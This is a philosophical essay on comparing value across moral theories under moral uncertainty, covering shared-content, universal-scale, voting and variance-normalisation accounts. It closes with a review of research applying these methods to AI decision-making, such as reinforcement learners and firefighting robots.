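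MacAskill and colleagues turn to the metaphysics of mass to make sense of amplification. Comparativists think the basic facts about mass are relations between objects, such as one object being more massive than another. Absolutists think each object has its own mass, and that the relations follow from these masses. Only absolutists can distinguish the actual world from one in which everything is twice as massive, because the relations are the same in both. In 1987, Brent Mundy developed an absolutist theory in which masses are abstract properties that exist whether or not any object has them.

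On the universal scale account, choiceworthiness works in the same way. Degrees of choiceworthiness exist necessarily, and moral theories differ over which degree each option has, as two physical theories might differ over the mass of a planet. Differences in value on two theories can be compared by comparing the degrees that the options would have if each theory were true. MacAskill and colleagues can therefore reply directly to the arbitrary-unit argument, because a theory now consists of more than its ordering. They add that absolutism makes sense of ordinary remarks, such as that something could have been better than it is.

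MacAskill and colleagues' main example supports a separate scale less strongly than it may seem to, because a shared-content account can also distinguish the two kinds of utilitarianism. Both count welfare as good, and the kinship version gives further value to a relationship. With the numbers above, welfare contributes 1 on each theory, and the relationship contributes another 2 on the kinship version. A separate scale is necessary only for theories that agree about everything else, including why acts are right or wrong, but differ in how much it all matters. MacAskill and colleagues believe there is a distinct theory of this sort for every possible multiple, but the example does not establish this.

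MacAskill and colleagues also report two objections from Tarsney. One is that even if options really have degrees of choiceworthiness, the moral theories a person finds plausible need not be about those degrees. They consider replying with "reference magnetism", the idea that our words refer more naturally to some properties than to others. On this view, anyone whose theory was about something else would have changed the subject. But they find it implausible that people with different views about the nature of morality are not even making coherent moral claims.

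They therefore prefer to limit the account to how people should compare theories if absolutism about choiceworthiness is true. Theories that depend on comparativism may then be incomparable with theories that depend on absolutism. This large concession leaves the universal scale account with much the same gap as Tarsney's proposal, which fails when Clara's credence in hedonism depends on robust moral realism.

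Tarsney's other objection concerns amplifying all of a person's theories at once. Two people could have the same credences and make the same comparisons between theories, except that everything matters twice as much on each of one person's theories as on the other's. A person would then have infinitely many such sets of credences to choose from, and whichever one they chose would almost certainly be wrong.

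MacAskill and colleagues accept that these sets of credences are different. They reply, using a weaker form of reference magnetism, that the degrees of choiceworthiness in the actual world determine which set a person has. This guarantees that at least some of her beliefs are roughly true. But the account then includes a distinction that makes no difference to any decision, because doubling every value never changes which option has the highest expected value.

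Stefan Riedener has proposed a constructivist account that assumes less about what exists. On this account, comparisons depend on the people who are morally uncertain. They result from ideal deliberation about what to do given one's uncertainty, guided by epistemic norms such as changing one's beliefs as little as possible. This would fit Clara's case well, because someone who begins to doubt only whether beauty is good has no reason to change her mind about pleasure.

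Riedener's account resembles Ross's suggestion that comparisons depend on what it is appropriate to do under moral uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues object that Ross reverses the order of explanation. For example, Kate might have a credence of 0.8 in common-sense views about how to spend her money and 0.2 in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to donate much of it to relieve extreme poverty. It seems that she should donate, but only because it is already clear that much more is at stake on Singer's view. Riedener can answer this objection if the norms of deliberation yield the comparison without relying on a prior judgement that Kate should donate.

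### Doing without theories

Carr's own alternative is to stop comparing theories. Whichever moral theory is correct, there is a true function that assigns values to options. A person can divide her credence among hypotheses about the values this function assigns, then maximize expected value in the usual way. Carr thinks no comparison between theories is necessary, because all the hypotheses are about the same function.

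Aboodi agrees that there is no difficulty once a person has justified credences of this kind, but asks how anyone could arrive at them. Someone unsure whether to eat fish might find a blog in which Singer recommends maximizing the expected value of one function, and an old manuscript in which the moral philosopher W. D. Ross recommends maximizing the expected value of another. He would be thinking about functions instead of theories, but he would still have no reason to believe that the two functions use the same unit.

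Aboodi thinks the prospects are better for Inti, who constructs both of her hypotheses from her own conflicting intuitions. Assuming that animal suffering is negligible, she rates eating the fish at 1 and going without it at −1. She then keeps the same unit and supposes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Going without the fish is still −1, because her frustration is as bad as before, but eating it is now −6. If she has equal credence in the two hypotheses, eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and going without it has one of −1, so she should go without.

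According to Aboodi, Inti's comparison is justified because she constructed both hypotheses with the same unit in mind. Aboodi does not consider their agreement about her frustration essential. But it is hard to say what keeping the same unit would mean unless something has the same value under both hypotheses. Inti's frustration seems to play the same role in her reasoning as pleasure does in Clara's.

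### Finding out which comparisons are true

Aboodi asks how a person can be justified in making a comparison. MacAskill and colleagues separate this from the question of what makes the comparison true, and they offer the universal scale only as an answer to the second question. They recommend using the ordinary methods of ethics to find out which comparisons are true. A person considers the many possible amplifications of a theory and divides their credence among them, using intuitions about cases and more theoretical arguments.

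People often compare value across moral theories by looking for parts the theories share. When they compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures, they assume that human lives have the same value on both. When they compare total utilitarianism with a version that counts only people who already exist, they use the value of existing people as the unit.

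They also use shared parts to decide what the woman who came to value everyone equally should believe. If she changed her mind because the new view is simpler, she should mostly believe Benthamite utilitarianism, which preserves her earlier view of strangers. If she changed it because she was struck by how arbitrary it is that she is close to some people and not others, she should mostly believe kinship utilitarianism, which preserves her earlier view of her friends. She has no comparable reason to believe a theory on which strangers matter a million times more than she used to think.

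The universal scale account and Tarsney's proposal will often support the same comparisons. Tarsney treats shared content as the basis of the comparison, while MacAskill and colleagues treat it as evidence about where theories lie on a scale that exists whether or not the theories share content.

This difference could matter when the shared parts conflict, as they do for the agent with three theories. Suppose she divides her credence equally among the three rows of the table. If the value of a hedon on Theory 1 is still set at 1, a hedon is worth about 0.61 on average and an epistemon about 0.78. The 4 epistemons are then worth slightly more than the 5 hedons, 3.11 to 3.06.

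But she could just as well have set the value of an epistemon on Theory 2 at 1. This halves every number in the bottom row and leaves the other rows unchanged. A hedon then has an average value of 0.5 and an epistemon about 0.61, so the 5 hedons are now worth more, by 2.50 to 2.44.

In the bottom row, an epistemon is worth twice as much on Theory 2 as on Theory 1. Compared with the other rows, knowledge could be worth more on Theory 2 or less on Theory 1. On the universal scale account, these are different possibilities, and the agent can have a credence in each. If there are only relations between the theories, these are two descriptions of the same possibility, and it is hard to see what would make one calculation correct and the other mistaken.

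In a related case, Tarsney assumes that the agent is certain how much a hedon is worth on classical utilitarianism, and he expects no interesting new difficulties from dropping this assumption. The three-theory case suggests that such a difficulty does arise, and it gives some reason to want a scale outside the theories. The agent would still need evidence about where each of her theories lies on that scale.

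## Theories that share too little, and the case of AI systems

Someone torn between utilitarianism and an absolute prohibition on killing may find nothing that both theories value in the same way. Tarsney has no general solution, but he tentatively suggests that she could hedge over part of her uncertainty and use a different rule for the rest.

Many opponents of moral hedging already recommend a two-level procedure. My Favourite Theory, for example, lets people hedge over the facts but not over moral theories. Tarsney suggests that people also hedge among the theories within each comparability class, and take a best guess, or use some other rule, only when choosing between classes.

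Suppose a person has a credence of 0.3 in an absolute prohibition on killing and 0.1 in each of seven consequentialist theories that agree about the value of pleasure but disagree about the value of beauty. Under My Favourite Theory, she obeys the prohibition, although she thinks consequentialism is more than twice as likely to be true. If she instead picks the most likely class of theories, she chooses consequentialism and maximizes expected value across its seven versions.

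This eases the problem of how to count theories, which the ninety-eight versions of prioritarianism raised for My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson and Torpman treat two theories as distinct unless the person is certain that they will never recommend different acts, so even a small doubt can split a theory. Such splits matter less if she counts classes of comparable theories instead. But Tarsney claims only to weaken the objection, and the problem returns if the classes are small. He also assumes that any two theories comparable with the same theory are comparable with each other. Otherwise classes could overlap, and it might be unclear which had the most credence.

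A best guess between classes also ignores the stakes. Tarsney describes an agent with equal credence in utilitarianism and Kantianism, who can push an innocent person in front of a trolley. This would save another innocent person and prevent $1,000 of damage to a third person's car. On utilitarianism the two lives cancel out, so the only reason to push is the car. Killing someone seems clearly more wrong on Kantianism than saving the car is good on utilitarianism. Yet if her credence in utilitarianism rose to 0.51, she would have to push if she followed her best guess. The case that led Gustafsson to abandon My Favourite Theory also applies unchanged to a best guess between classes when each class contains a single theory.

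### Voting between incomparable theories

MacAskill and colleagues recommend different rules depending on how much information the theories provide. When theories are comparable, people should maximize expected choiceworthiness. When theories only rank options, people should use the Borda rule, a voting method that gives an option one point for each alternative it beats. They then multiply the points an option earns on each theory by their credence in that theory.

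In one of their cases, the person has these beliefs:

| Credence | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | A, B, C |
| 0.34 | B, C, A |
| 0.31 | C, B, A |

Option A scores 0.35 × 2 = 0.70, B scores 0.35 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 = 1.34, and C scores 0.34 + 0.31 × 2 = 0.96, so the person should choose B. My Favourite Theory selects A, even though her credence that A is the worst option is 0.65.

The Borda rule works less well when theories also say how much better one option is than another. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two theories and equal credence in each:

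| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 100 |

The Borda rule produces a three-way tie, although B is nearly the best option on both theories. Taking the numbers at face value favours C over B, by 50 to 49.5, but only because Theory 2 happens to use larger numbers. If Theory 2's numbers are divided by ten, so that both theories run from 0 to 10, B wins with 9 against 5 for each of the others.

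For theories like these, MacAskill and colleagues recommend equalizing the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. In this example, this has the same result as equalizing the ranges. They want incomparable theories to have influence in proportion to the person's credence in them, and they argue that only equalizing variance achieves this. They offer it as a way to choose when no true comparison is available, and they deny that it reveals how theories really compare.

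The method's results depend on which options one includes. If one equalizes variance over only two options, every theory that distinguishes between them gets a difference of the same size. The option with more credence behind it then wins, whatever the stakes. Equalizing over a wider set of possible choices avoids this, but someone has to decide what belongs in the set.

### Humans, animals and the choice of unit

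Using a voting method for theories that are comparable can lead to the wrong decision. MacAskill and colleagues, who cite Tarsney on such cases, compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures and values an animal's life at half a human's.

The table includes their three options and an invented fourth of 60 humans and 200 animals. The last column divides the all-creatures values by five so that both theories have a range of 100.

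| Option | Humans only | All creatures | All creatures, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans or animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 60 humans, 200 animals | 60 | 160 | 32 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Suppose someone has equal credence in the two theories and must choose between 100 humans and the mixed population of 60 humans and 200 animals. With a human life as the shared unit, the 100 humans are worth 100 and the mixed population is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 160 = 110. If the theories are instead given equal ranges, the 100 humans are worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 and the mixed population is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 32 = 46, so the ranking reverses. Equalizing the variance over all four options also ranks the 100 humans higher, by about 61 to 47.

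The rescaling creates the same kind of mismatch as Lockhart's rule did in Clara's case, because a human life becomes worth only a fifth as much if animals matter too. Any structural account, which considers only the shape of each theory's values, has this problem.

MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point with Meursault, who stops believing first that art matters, then that other people's interests do, and finally that his own happiness does. Intuitively, less is at stake on each successive view. On a structural account, however, each loss makes whatever he still values more important, until he becomes completely indifferent and everything suddenly stops mattering.

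Structural accounts also allow too many comparisons. Beth is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value, but she is certain that if both do, they are incomparable. It seems reasonable for her to conclude that a theory on which only pleasure matters is incomparable with one on which only accomplishment matters, but a structural account would compare them anyway. Voting may still help Beth decide what to do, as long as she doesn't treat the resulting exchange rate as a fact about the two goods.

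### When one theory dominates

A drawback of a shared unit is that it can let a theory determine what someone should do even if their credence in it is low. If two theories agree about the value of each person or animal they both count, much more will often be at stake according to the theory that counts more people or animals.

Total utilitarianism and prior-existence utilitarianism, which counts only people who already exist, can be compared using existing people's wellbeing as the common unit. Suppose one policy would give existing people 1,000 units of wellbeing, while another would give them nothing but lead to future lives containing 1,000,000 units. With a credence of only 0.01 in total utilitarianism and the rest in prior-existence utilitarianism, the first policy has an expected value of 1,000 and the second 10,000. The second has the higher expected value whenever the credence in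 total utilitarianism is above 0.001.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that some theories do have higher stakes than others, and that higher stakes should count for more, as they do under factual uncertainty. If a rescue team can either save one sailor for certain or search a ship with a 1 per cent chance of having 1,000 people aboard, there is a strong case for searching the ship. Equalizing the theories' ranges would reduce the influence of total utilitarianism, but only by implying that existing people matter far less if future people matter too.

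This is a good reply when the credence is modest and the stakes are large but not extreme. The reply becomes harder to accept as the credence shrinks and the number of possible future people grows. But as with Pascal's Wager, that difficulty is a problem for maximizing expected value in general more than for the shared unit.

### Moral uncertainty in AI systems

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) applied these ideas to programs that learn by trial and error to maximize reward. Each moral theory supplies its own reward. Following MacAskill's doctoral thesis, they recommend merging all comparable theories into one by maximizing expected choiceworthiness, then holding a vote between the merged theory and the rest.

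This is close to Tarsney's procedure, with a vote in place of the best guess. The order of the steps matters, because the merged theory favours the mixed population if one merges the two utilitarian theories about humans and animals first, while the vote favours the 100 humans if one equalizes them separately. Tarsney's proposal could help a designer decide which theories to merge and at what rate, but Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments involve a conflict between utilitarianism and deontology, and they treat these two theories as incomparable.

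They tested two voting methods in a simple grid world where a trolley will hit several people unless the program diverts it towards one bystander. On utilitarianism, each person harmed counts as −1, while on deontology, diverting the trolley counts as −1 and doing nothing as 0. In "Nash voting", a separate learner for each theory uses a limited budget of votes to get the best result by that theory's standards. When there was only one decision to make, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were in danger. The other method equalized the theories' variance across the situations the program might face. With this method, the more people were in danger, the less credence in utilitarianism was needed for the program to divert the trolley.

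But equalizing variance had a serious flaw. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option, worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. The program never chose it, but its presence often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

The same effect occurs in a single choice with five people in danger and credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Without the doomsday option, equalizing variance makes the difference in value between diverting the trolley and doing nothing the same size on both theories, so the trolley should be diverted. Adding the doomsday option shrinks the utilitarian advantage of diverting the trolley to about 0.03 and the deontological advantage of doing nothing to about 0.22. Weighted by credence, these advantages are about 0.018 and 0.088, so doing nothing is now the better choice. A shared unit would prevent this reversal,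 because adding an option would not change the relative value of the others.

The counting problem appeared in this work too. Ecoffet and Lehman considered a voting scheme in which each theory's vote is the square root of its credence. Utilitarianism with credence 0.6 then beats deontology with credence 0.4, by 0.77 to 0.63. But if the designer splits deontology into two versions with credence 0.2 each, their combined vote is 0.89 and deontology wins, even though both versions recommend the same actions as the original. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by multiplying votes by credence instead.

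Later researchers have paid more attention to domination. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. The left room scores −1 on utilitarianism and −10,000 on deontology, while the right room scores −2 and −1,000. If the robot's credence in deontology is just 0.01, the expected values are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so it enters the right room.

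Szabo and colleagues proved that every set of theories and options has this vulnerability. One can always add theories, with as little total credence as one likes, that will determine the ranking under expected choiceworthiness. They propose discarding the most extreme valuations before averaging, or using the credence-weighted median valuation. They proved that theories with a combined credence below one half cannot dominate the median. But if any theory has a credence above one half, it alone determines the median, however much is at stake on the others. For instance, if the humans-only theory had a credence of 0.51, animals would not count at all.

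These results assume that the theories already share a scale. Szabo and colleagues chose deontological values in the thousands to reflect the force of moral obligations, but they do not explain why a deontological unit should equal a utilitarian one. Without that explanation, it is unclear whether the robot is giving too much weight to an unlikely theory or its designers have chosen the wrong numbers.

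Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, also take the theories' numbers as given. They argue that a robot should give a theory less weight where it cannot apply the theory reliably, for example because it lacks the computing power to predict consequences. In their example, the robot starts with credences of 0.6 in one form of utilitarianism and 0.4 in another. The left room is better on both theories, with values of 1 and 4 compared with 0 and 3 for the right room.

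The second theory includes a simple rule that favours the right room and requires no difficult predictions. Szabo and Modgil therefore change the credences to about 0.13 and 0.87 for the right room only. The left room now scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room scores 0.87 × 3, or about 2.61. They prove that a broad class of methods can in this way select an option that is worse on every theory. They regard this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined group.

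It seems better to treat the result as a reason not to vary moral credences from option to option. If the robot cannot predict consequences well, that is uncertainty about the facts, which can be included in each option's expected value on each theory. Szabo and Modgil leave domination by low-credence theories to future work.

Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, do without a common scale. The people responsible for a system rank the moral theories in order of priority, with ties allowed, and a planning algorithm looks for the course of action least likely to leave grounds for moral regret. Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal his neighbour's. No theory can dominate merely because it uses large numbers. But with a strict order of priority, a minor concern on a higher-ranked theory can outweigh a grave concern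 on a lower-ranked one.

None of this work uses Tarsney's proposal to set a common scale. Neither Ecoffet and Lehman nor Szabo and Modgil cite him. Szabo and colleagues cite only his separate paper on moral uncertainty for deontologists.

### One person's doubts and many people's values

Much of the work on AI also addresses a different problem from Tarsney's. Szabo and Modgil use a theory's credence to represent the share of people who support it, and Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers could set credences from their own beliefs or from a survey. Tarsney's argument concerns one agent's beliefs. Clara can use pleasure as a common unit because she is certain how good it is. If a hedonist and a pluralist disagree about beauty, there may be no single person whose certainty about pleasure links their views, and comparing how much each cares about pleasure raises separate questions.

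The share of people who accept a theory is also different from the probability that it is true. A designer who is personally unsure whether animals matter could use Tarsney's method, but one who wants to respect the views of a divided public needs a theory of fair compromise. Equal influence is a more natural aim for such a compromise than for one person weighing several theories.

The choice between 100 humans and the mixed population shows how the two problems differ. With a human life as the unit, the mixed population is better whenever the credence in the theory that counts animals is above 0.4. For one person with a credence of 0.41, choosing it is ordinary moral hedging. But if 41 per cent of the public held that theory and 59 per cent the humans-only theory, the minority would prevail under the same calculation because it counts more creatures. The majority could reasonably ask why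 that should decide the choice.
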